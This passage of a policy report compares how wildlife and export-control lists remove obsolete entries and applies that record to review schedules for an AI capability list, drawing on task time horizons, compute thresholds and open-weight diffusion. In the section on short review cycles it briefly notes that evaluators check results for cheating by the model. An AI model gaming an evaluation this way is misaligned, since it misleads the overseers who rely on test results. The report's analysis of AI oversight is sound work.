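*Streamlining CITES* (Vorhies, Kalandarishvili and colleagues, 2025), a brief for a South African research institute and an international hunting council, argues that the conference's core job is listing and delisting species. It proposes cutting most of the conference's other business, to give governments more time to judge each proposal, and abolishing the Animals and Plants Committees. But these committees run the Periodic Review, so without a replacement only ad hoc proposals would remain, and obscure entries would have even less chance of attention.

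### Voting rules that protect existing entries

If demanding voting rules were the main obstacle, Wassenaar should have the fewest removals and the American agencies the most. The pathogen list fits. But Wassenaar's members agreed unanimously to delete 16 paragraphs in 2014, while American agencies that need no vote removed nothing from the pathogen list in 2017 and take few species off the endangered list. The European Commission could delete a high-risk use unless another institution objected, and its first assessment proposed no deletions. (The high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply, so this is weak evidence.)

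The 2025 CITES votes are more telling. Of the five proposals to delete or downgrade species that failed, four have published counts, and none of the four won even a simple majority:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrade the peregrine falcon | 61 | 74 | 7 |
| Delete some populations of African padauk | 51 | 57 | 20 |
| Delete some populations of red doussié, a timber tree | 49 | 56 | 24 |
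| Downgrade the south-western black rhinoceros | 28 | 80 | 9 |

The two-thirds rule stopped the downgrade of Parlatore's podocarp in committee, where the vote was 69 to 38 in favor. Argentina brought the proposal back on the last day of the conference, with a zero export quota for wild specimens in commercial trade, and governments adopted it by consensus. This compromise prevented most of the changes that a downgrade normally brings. In a debate on guitarfishes at the same conference, opponents of a zero quota argued that it was effectively an Appendix I listing.

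The two-thirds rule favors the existing list, so it blocks additions as well as removals. A proposal to put the striped hyena on Appendix I failed despite a vote of 75 to 47 in favor, and one to list a tarantula with 14 look-alikes failed despite a vote of 72 to 54. Both later passed in weaker forms.

The consensus rule probably matters more, but both deletions and additions at Wassenaar fell after 2022, which suggests that the rule may block changes mainly when members are already in conflict.

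None of the four explanations is enough alone. Most of the quick removals were handled by an office that was responsible for making the change, had the staff to prepare it and had few others to persuade. Australia was in that position with its extinct mammals. The American departments had the authority all along, but made their largest cuts after a president told them to shorten the list.

### Whether few removals mean an accurate list

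All of this assumes that there are obsolete entries to remove, and an accurate list would have few. CITES's *Revision of Resolution Conf. 14.8 (Rev. CoP16) on Periodic Review of species* (2016) allows for this by defining success as an objective evaluation of a species and treating advice to keep the listing as an equal success. That definition is sensible, but the review's results cannot show whether the rest of the list is accurate, because the committees examine so little of it.

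Independent studies can test the list. Challender and colleagues began with 38,245 species that the IUCN Red List classed as threatened or Near Threatened. They searched the assessments for 53 phrases, such as "commercial use", and for 11 codes that record hunting, collecting, logging or fishing as a threat. This left 21,745 candidates. A computer program sorted about 9,300 of them, and people read the assessments of the rest, placing each species in one of three groups: likely to be threatened by international trade, unlikely to be, or impossible to judge.

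The researchers found 2,211 species in the "likely" group. CITES covered 1,307 of these (59%) and did not list the other 904. The researchers leaned towards assuming risk, and warn that a species in this group might not meet the CITES criteria. But the total would rise to 8,796 if every species they could not judge turned out to be threatened by trade.

Frank and Wilcove had earlier studied a smaller set of 958 Red List species endangered by international trade and found that 28% had no CITES protection, according to the University of Chicago's *Hundreds of species at risk due to slow policy process*. Of the species whose waiting times they studied, 62% had waited as long as 19 years for a listing or were still waiting up to 24 years after first being considered. Almost all of the most heavily harvested species were covered, but 30% to 40% of the others were not, as one of the researchers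 explains in the University of Chicago's *Hundreds of threatened species still waiting for protection from international trade*.

Both studies measure missing entries rather than obsolete ones. They still weaken the objection, because accuracy cannot explain the stability of a list that omits hundreds of species threatened by trade. Governments are slow to correct even the errors that campaigners press them about, and are probably no quicker to correct those that nobody mentions.

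There is much less direct evidence on obsolete entries. Challender and colleagues left out species of Least Concern, the Red List's safest category, so their data cannot show how many listed species are safe from trade. The 1,307 species are only about 3% of the appendices, but the other 97% are not necessarily obsolete. Many have no Red List assessment, others are listed as look-alikes, and controls may be keeping some of them safe. In Morton's study, species of Least Concern had the highest yearly trade volumes in every group except birds. Those animals might need no controls, or they might be doing well because governments manage the trade.

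CITES has considered measuring this itself. In 2022, its draft indicator for how many listed species meet the criteria gave the baseline as "to be determined". The Secretariat later proposed a further indicator, the share of listed species that trade was unlikely to threaten. The EU supported the idea, China said it lacked scientific rigour, and New Zealand pointed out that the count would include look-alikes, which governments list because they resemble other species, not because trade threatens them (CITES 2024). The Secretariat then suggested an index of extinction risk across whole groups of species. Such an index can show whether listed birds, for example, are doing better or worse overall, but not which entries are obsolete.

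New Zealand's objection is fair, though reviewers could count look-alikes separately. Missing data is a harder problem. CITES lists 29,349 orchid species, more than two-thirds of all the species it lists, but the Red List had assessed only 2,023 orchids by 2023. A count is feasible now for mammals, birds and amphibians, because the Red List covers at least 85% of the CITES-listed species in each group. Challender and colleagues suggest using their method to find species whose controls governments could relax, and much of the sorting would be automatic.

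The best evidence so far of obsolete CITES entries is the Periodic Review. About half of its finished animal reviews found the listing too strict, though the species were not a random sample. The objection is stronger for American endangered species, because biologists who scored 50 of them found most in poor condition.

### The peregrine falcon vote

Reviewers can disagree even about a species with plenty of data. According to CITES's *Consideration of Proposals for Amendment of Appendices I and II* (2025), Canada and the United States proposed in 2025 to move the peregrine falcon from Appendix I to Appendix II, in line with the precautionary measures in the listing criteria. Kuwait, Britain, China and other supporters argued that the bird no longer met the biological criteria for Appendix I. BirdLife International, which assesses birds for the Red List, told the conference that some of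 the data behind the 2021 assessment was poor but that the species still appeared to be of Least Concern worldwide.

Opponents doubted that the global data was good enough. Mongabay's *Peregrine falcons retain trade protections despite downlisting bid by Canada and US* (2025) reports that they also cited bird flu, which falcons can catch from their prey, and continuing illegal trade. Pakistan's delegates said this trade was a problem in their own country. Iran lobbied other governments before the vote. It argued that a downgrade would "normalize trade" and could undo decades of conservation, according to Iran Daily's *Iran presses to block down‑listing of peregrine falcon at CITES CoP20*.

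New Zealand offered a compromise, a zero quota for commercial exports of wild-caught birds, but the sponsors' proposal lost the vote even with the quota added. A zero quota saved the podocarp proposal two days later, so opponents of the falcon's downgrade were evidently worried about more than legal exports from the wild. They may have feared that traders would pass off wild birds as captive-bred, or that a looser listing would encourage demand.

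Governments had rejected a similar proposal in 2016. Mongabay calls that defeat overwhelming, but Levine, in *Peregrine falcon downlisting*, gives the count as 52 in favor and 57 against, with 12 abstentions. Conservation groups objected at the time to the unregulated capture of wild peregrines for falconry, mostly for buyers in the Middle East. Levine adds that the species' condition and the threats to it vary across the more than 200 countries where it occurs. Support among those voting fell from 48% in 2016 to 45% in 2025, despite nine more years of evidence.

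The groups that followed the vote disagreed about it. Jones called the falcon proposal and others like it "dangerous". TRAFFIC (2025), an organisation that monitors wildlife trade, said the decision ignored evidence of recovery and of well-managed trade. The International Association for Falconry also regretted the result in *CITES CoP*, and called the peregrine's recovery one of the most notable conservation successes of recent times. Falconers have an interest in easier trade, but TRAFFIC's agreement makes it harder to dismiss their complaint as self-interest.

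The supporters had the better case on the biological test for Appendix I, because a bird of Least Concern worldwide is hard to describe as threatened with extinction. The opponents' best arguments were about enforcement. That is a legitimate reason for caution, but illegal trade in Pakistan shows that an Appendix I listing doesn't prevent smuggling. If governments keep a recovered species on the strictest list until smuggling stops everywhere, few widely traded species will ever leave it.

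### The dispute over look-alike species

In 2025 Britain proposed a review of how governments use the criterion that lets them list look-alike species. The review might have shown which look-alike listings were still useful, but it would not itself have removed any entries.

The Center for Biological Diversity urged governments to reject the idea. It argued that look-alike listings spare border officials the slow work of telling similar species apart, and that Britain's proposal focused on paperwork and left out this benefit. It also warned that traders move from one species to the next as controls tighten or stocks run out. It cites a study in which people in the turtle trade said that two previously neglected groups of American turtles had recently become popular as pets. Listing similar species early can protect them before traders turn to them.

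TRAFFIC worried about unnecessary listings that governments adopt because enforcement is difficult. The *CoP20 Voting Guide* (2025) from FACE, a European hunting federation, also recommended supporting the review.

The committee voted on two versions. The EU was willing to ask governments how they interpreted the criterion but did not want a study, and a text with its amendments failed 59 to 63. Britain's version, which Colombia had softened by calling the study an "assessment", received 79 votes to 40, one vote short of two-thirds. On 4 December, the day before the conference ended, governments voted 98 to 27 against reopening the debate. TRAFFIC describes the review as deferred, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that the conference rejected it.

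A proposal to list guggul, an Asian resin tree, passed the next day by 79 votes to 39. The vote on the look-alike review had been 79 to 40.

The two African timber trees show why a review might have been useful. Opponents said that both still met the look-alike criterion. Supporters of the padauk proposal replied that identification technology had improved, and opponents answered that many countries could not obtain it. A look-alike entry becomes obsolete when customs officers can reliably tell the species apart, as the Soviet Union said of two gulls in 1987. A study could measure whether officers can do so with African timber, but governments had to vote on the trees without one.

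## How often an AI capability list would need review

An AI capability list would go out of date faster than a list of birds or even computers. If progress continues at the rate testers reported in November 2026, a yearly review followed by a year of legal work would leave governments enforcing a text written for systems that could handle tasks only about a hundredth as long as the newest systems could. Governments would probably need to update the numbers on the list twice a year. A dangerous capability does not become safe when more systems have it, so the speed of progress is a much poorer guide to when entries should be removed.

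### From an interval to a number of doublings

Let R be the review interval, L the decision lag and d the technology's doubling time, all in months. Reviewers write an entry from the evidence they have when a review starts. The next review starts R months later, and its result takes legal effect L months after that. The old entry therefore rests on evidence that is R + L months old by the time the new one replaces it. Over that period the technology doubles (R + L)/d times, which means it grows by a factor of 2^((R + L)/d).

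METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, publishes the best-known estimate of d. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

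| Review interval (months) | Decision lag (months) | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 3 times |
| 6 | 3 | 2.5 | 6 times |
| 12 | 0 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 12 | 12 | 6.7 | 100 times |
| 12 | 14, the fastest Wassenaar deletion | 7.2 | 150 times |
| 72, a long CITES cycle | 0 | 20 | 1 million times |

The last row illustrates how badly a review timetable designed for wildlife fits AI. It assumes that the trend holds for six years, which nobody can know.

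A new text is already L months old on the day it takes effect, so the age of the text in force ranges from L to R + L, and shortening the review interval R cannot bring it below L. If Wassenaar's experts met every week but their decisions still took 14 months to reach national law, the text would always be at least 3.9 doublings behind. To keep the text within k doublings, with a doubling time of d months, the interval can be at most kd − L. At the current rate, staying within two doublings would require a review at least every 4.2 months if the lag were three months, and would be impossible if the lag were eight months.

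The result also depends heavily on the doubling time, d. In January 2026 one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), still put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months. At seven months, a yearly review with a one-year lag means 3.4 doublings, or growth of about 11 times instead of 100. A lawmaker who had relied on that trend and wanted to stay within two doublings could have allowed 14 months for the review interval and lag combined. If d were 3.6 months, there would be almost four doublings in those 14 months.

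The doubling time may shrink again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate uses a different index, so it cannot simply be applied to the 3.6-month figure, but it is a reason not to write a fixed review interval into a law that is hard to amend.

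Statistical error in the trend matters less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of up to 10% in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the hundredfold figure between 67 and 170.

### What time horizons leave out

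A model's time horizon can grow a hundredfold without the model becoming a hundred times more dangerous. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success criteria a computer can check, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They don't test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or persuade a voter. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

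One doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete can represent much more progress than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Counting doublings is still a reasonable way to compare review intervals.

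The level also varies widely by subject. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, although its follow-up work found similar exponential trends across domains. Judgement may be harder to improve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found recent acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically.

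An entry for cyberattacks might therefore go out of date at roughly the 3.6-month rate, while an entry for persuasion could do so more slowly. Reviewers would ideally estimate d separately for each entry, but nobody has published a comparable trend for most of the capabilities that governments worry about.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even the software figures are misleading. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's, and the gap with OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. The comparison converts scores from another index into time horizons, so it does not directly test METR's measurements. But a regulator cares about what systems do outside a benchmark, and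 if that improves more slowly, d is longer and the list can go longer between reviews.

That is less reassuring for misuse than for office work. An employer may need a model to succeed 98% of the time before trusting it with a task, but someone trying to break into a computer network can let it fail 50 times and use the one attempt that works. For entries about deliberate attacks, even the 50% horizon may be too strict a measure.

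### Compute thresholds drift in two directions

The training-compute thresholds in EU and Californian law, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, can become outdated in two opposite ways.

Better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Epoch AI describes each innovation as shifting the curve that links computation to capability, so a developer can reach the old level with less or a higher level with the same amount. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets out three similar estimates of the pace:

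- Epoch AI found that the training computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.
- Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated about threefold a year.

The agreement is partly luck, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the computation needed to run a model, not to train it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a fourth, far higher estimate, based on the models that reached each capability level with the least training computation so far. The training computation needed fell 60-fold a year on one way of averaging the results and about 16-fold on another. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and learn from stronger models'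 outputs, which probably explains some of the difference.

Epoch AI's scores for individual models show how this affects a threshold. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. The table uses figures that Epoch AI published with its comparison of open and closed models.

| Model | Release | Training operations (estimate) | Capabilities index |
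|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Grok 4 half a year later with about 1/86 of the computation. It falls below the EU threshold, while the much weaker GPT-4 is above it. The Grok figure is speculative, and the count for any model omits the computation used for other models it may have learned from. Even if the ratio were off by a factor of ten, Kimi K2.5 would have used much less computation than Grok 4. Several other leading open-weight models of 2025, including ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, also used between 4 and 5 × 10^24 operations.

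The largest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the existing trend at 4.6 times a year and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection ranges from 10 to 80, depending mainly on investment. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either deal with many models or raise the threshold over time.

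More recent figures also show rapid growth, though none isolates single training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Josh You also reports, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that Anthropic's spending on computing has risen fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These spending figures include the cost of running models for customers.

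The correct adjustment depends on what the threshold is for. Suppose lawmakers set it at 10^25 and efficiency improves threefold a year while the largest runs grow 4.6-fold:

| Purpose | Yearly change | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep covering the same capability | Divide by 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Keep covering only the largest models | Multiply by 4.6 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

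After two years the two answers differ by a factor of about 190. Leaving the number unchanged serves neither purpose, and reviewing it more often doesn't help until someone has chosen between them. The old Wassenaar limit on computers had the same ambiguity, but officials nearly always resolved it by raising the limit as computers on the market became faster.

The precision of such a threshold is also limited because many developers don't publish their training computation. Epoch AI sometimes infers it from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known figures. Its search for models above 10^25 found 33, plus 22 more that it could not confidently place above or below that level. With a six-month interval and a three-month lag, a threshold meant to track capability would drift by a factor of about 2.3 between updates, which is roughly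 the average error of Epoch's method. Faster updates would be worthwhile only if developers had to report the true figures.

### When a capability entry becomes obsolete

A capability entry has no numerical threshold that progress can make outdated. For example, an entry might cover systems that give an untrained person enough help to make a known biological weapon. If one system meets it this year and 20 do next year, the entry still describes the danger equally well, and there are more systems to control. So the doublings in the first table mostly indicate how soon reviewers would need to add or tighten entries. An entry becomes obsolete when defences make the capability harmless, or when the capability is so widely available that controlling it achieves nothing.

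Cybersecurity offers an example of the first. When a software maker publishes the code for a security fix before sending it to users, an attacker can study the code, find the flaw and attack people who don't have the fix yet. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did this to the Firefox browser. It produced working attacks for six releases at about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. If browser makers shipped every fix as soon as they published its code, this capability would lose most of its value and reviewers could remove its entry. They could check this from release dates, a simple test like those that helped the "never traded" deletions at CITES.

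GLM-5.3 is also relevant to the second route, because it is an open-weight model. Anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines, and neither its developer nor a government can recall the copies. Several groups have measured how far the best models of this kind trail the best closed ones:

| Published | Subject | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
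| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The August figure comes from the British government's AI safety institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the other figures come from Epoch AI. The rows measure different things, so the table doesn't show a steadily widening gap.

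The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably the better guide to a dangerous capability that developers haven't trained for. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

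If a capability spreads three to ten months after it first appears, a yearly review with a one-year lag would leave the entry unchanged for 14 to 21 months after anyone could download it. This is a weaker case for fast removal than it appears, because developers published those models while no international list restricted them. A list that stopped developers from releasing weights would lengthen the delay before a capability spreads, and reviewers who treated today's delay as inevitable would be removing the control that might change it. The effect depends heavily on who joins. If the main Chinese developers stayed outside, a list could do little about models like GLM-5.3.

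Wide availability doesn't make a capability harmless. Users can remove an open-weight model's guardrails, as Semafor notes, so the danger may be greatest when the entry seems most futile. American auditors similarly found that some computers were both common and useful to weapon designers. It will often be sensible to narrow the entry to the more dangerous systems that have not spread yet. Governments would then have to deal with the rest in other ways, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or speeding up software updates.

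### A fixed short cycle

The simplest response to rapid progress is to review the whole list every three or six months. Companies then know when the list may change, and obscure entries get the same attention as famous ones.

Reviews take up reviewers' time. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon. Its staff run every task six times, around a thousand runs in all, and then check suspicious results for cheating by the model. METR has limited capacity, and as of May 2026 it had published no time horizon for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If a list had five entries and testing a model against each entry took one team a week, testing 30 models once would take 150 weeks of work, or three teams working all year. Testing 200 models in a year would take about 19 teams. Tests of biological skills could take longer, since some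 need laboratory work.

The tests also become too easy as AI models improve. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it lacked enough long tasks, and it has since had to add harder ones. Having two people each attempt 50 new 30-hour tasks would alone take 3,000 hours of skilled work, and the tasks might be too easy a year later.

The main objection to frequent review is that an overworked body would confirm entries without examining them. Reviews of the US pathogen list already finish years late, even though the list is short. Frequent reviews also favour whoever can afford to attend all of them. A company with a permanent legal team can request the same exemption every six months until it succeeds, while a university biologist who thinks the entry should stay may attend only once.

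The organisers of the International AI Safety Report shortened its cycle without producing the full report more often. Around a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio write the report, which assesses the evidence on general-purpose AI. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the next in February 2026. The organisers decided that a yearly report could not keep pace with the field, so they published two shorter "Key Updates" in between. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. The updates cut the longest wait for new findings from about a year to less than nine months.

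A capability list could follow the report's pattern of a full review once a year and short updates on whatever had changed most. Matching the report's speed would be harder. The report is not binding, so its findings need no legal steps after publication, but a company that suddenly needs a licence will want notice and a chance to object.

### Events that trigger a review

Reviewers could instead wait for a defined event: an open-weight model demonstrates a listed capability in independent tests, the time horizon doubles twice, or someone uses a listed capability to cause serious harm. This saves work in quiet periods and brings reviews forward if progress speeds up. But somebody still has to watch for these events all year, which reduces the saving.

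The change that triggers a review also has to be larger than the measurement error. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, an increase that would take slightly more than a year at the current rate of progress. Errors in earlier estimates were about a factor of two in either direction, so a rule that started a review after a single doubling would often be triggered by measurement error.

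The main objection is that developers control much of the evidence. METR had unusually deep access for its Anthropic assessment and could publish its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other AI developers. That may well be true, but the redactions also mean that outsiders could not have checked whether a trigger based on the same data had been met. A legal duty to show the data to the reviewing body in confidence would solve part of the problem.

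Triggers can also distort what gets reviewed. People notice harm more than its absence, so a list that relied on incidents to prompt reviews would mostly gain entries, as the European Commission's search of press reports suggests. Reviewers would need separate triggers for loosening controls, such as a new defence that works in tests. The obvious trigger, an open-weight model that meets the entry's criteria, gives developers a bad incentive. A company that wanted a control removed could release such a model and then cite it as proof that the control was futile.

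### A technical body that adjusts the numbers

Lawmakers could set the list's purpose and let a technical body recalculate the thresholds. Of these designs, this one would shorten the decision lag the most, because routine adjustments would not need a treaty vote or a new statute. The body would need access to developers' training records and permanent staff who can estimate efficiency gains. Without the records, its estimates would be off by a factor of two or more.

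The main worry is pressure to loosen the thresholds. A company just above a threshold gains a lot if it rises, and no one else loses enough to fight the change. Companies, or governments acting for them, have already pushed to raise both the EU threshold and the American computer limit. A body with discretion over the number would face this pressure every time it met.

Lawmakers could protect it by fixing the purpose and the method in advance. If the purpose is to keep covering the same capability, the body would publish its estimate of efficiency gains and divide the threshold by that estimate, and a company that wanted a higher threshold would have to challenge the estimate. A cap on each change would limit mistakes, but it would be hard to set. A limit of threefold a year would roughly fit the three similar estimates of progress but would be far too tight if the 16-fold or 60-fold figure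 is right.

Another safeguard would let the body lower a threshold on its own but require lawmakers' consent to raise it. This would protect well against lobbying, but the list would probably fill with ordinary models over time, because lowering a threshold would be easier than raising it.

### Separate clocks for numbers and capabilities

Numerical thresholds go out of date through steady growth, while capability entries go out of date as defences improve and the capabilities spread, so a list could review each on its own timetable. This would reduce the work, because reviewers wouldn't have to reconsider whether biological weapons are dangerous every time they updated a threshold. But governments would have to run two procedures and keep the results consistent.

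The main objection to this design is that changing a threshold can remove an entry in practice while leaving it on the list. If the technical body raised a threshold a hundredfold, an entry might cover no existing system, even though no one had decided to delete it. When the United States changed its formula for computers in 2006, it released nearly all the machines that had recently needed strict licences. The body should therefore have to publish how many known models each change would release, and refer any large release to whoever decides on removals.

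Wrongly removing an entry is more serious for AI than for wildlife. Governments can relist a species if trade in it appears after its removal. But if a developer publishes a model with a delisted capability, relisting that capability doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

Frequent reviews make it cheaper to be careful about removing entries. Suppose an entry costs developers $10 million a year, and reviewers see a 5% chance that removing it now would lead to $1 billion of harm, an expected loss of $50 million. If the next review would settle the doubt, waiting six months for it costs $5 million and is clearly worthwhile, but waiting six years costs $60 million, which is more than the expected loss. Frequent reviews should therefore make reviewers more willing to keep a doubtful entry for one more cycle, although if they always found a reason to wait, the list would end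 up as stale as before.

### A possible schedule

The schedule below is this reference's own inference from the growth rates, diffusion lags and review records above, not a proposal from any source.

| Part of the list | Regular review | Longest decision lag | Extra review if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | 6 months | 3 months | A model well below the threshold matches one well above it |
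| Test scores that define a capability level | 6 months | 3 months | The relevant measure doubles twice |
| Capability entries | 12 months | 6 months | An open-weight model meets the entry, or a new defence works in tests |

In the nine months between the evidence and the replacement of a test score, the time horizon would double 2.5 times, growing about sixfold. In the 18 months for capability entries, it would double five times. That delay would be far too long for a test score but is more tolerable for a description of harm, provided that the extra reviews catch sudden changes. Removing an entry would require the same finding at two consecutive reviews. Until then, the entry would move to a lower tier, where companies would still have to test for the capability but would not need permission to release a model. With regular yearly reviews, removal would come about a year and a half after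 the first review.

Current institutions could not meet this timetable. The EU's objection period alone would use up the three months the schedule allows for changing numbers, and Wassenaar's fastest deletions take more than four times as long. To meet the timetable, changes to numbers would have to take effect almost immediately, with lawmakers able to overturn them afterwards. Governments may reasonably refuse to give a technical body that power. If they do, they should expect the numbers to be several doublings out of date and set them with a wide margin.

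The six-month interval shouldn't be permanent either; it should shorten if progress accelerates. A law could require a review every six months, or sooner if an agreed measure has doubled twice since the last review. The six-month deadline would still trigger a review if the measure stopped working, which may happen because METR's testers found that the capabilities they track are becoming harder to measure as they improve.
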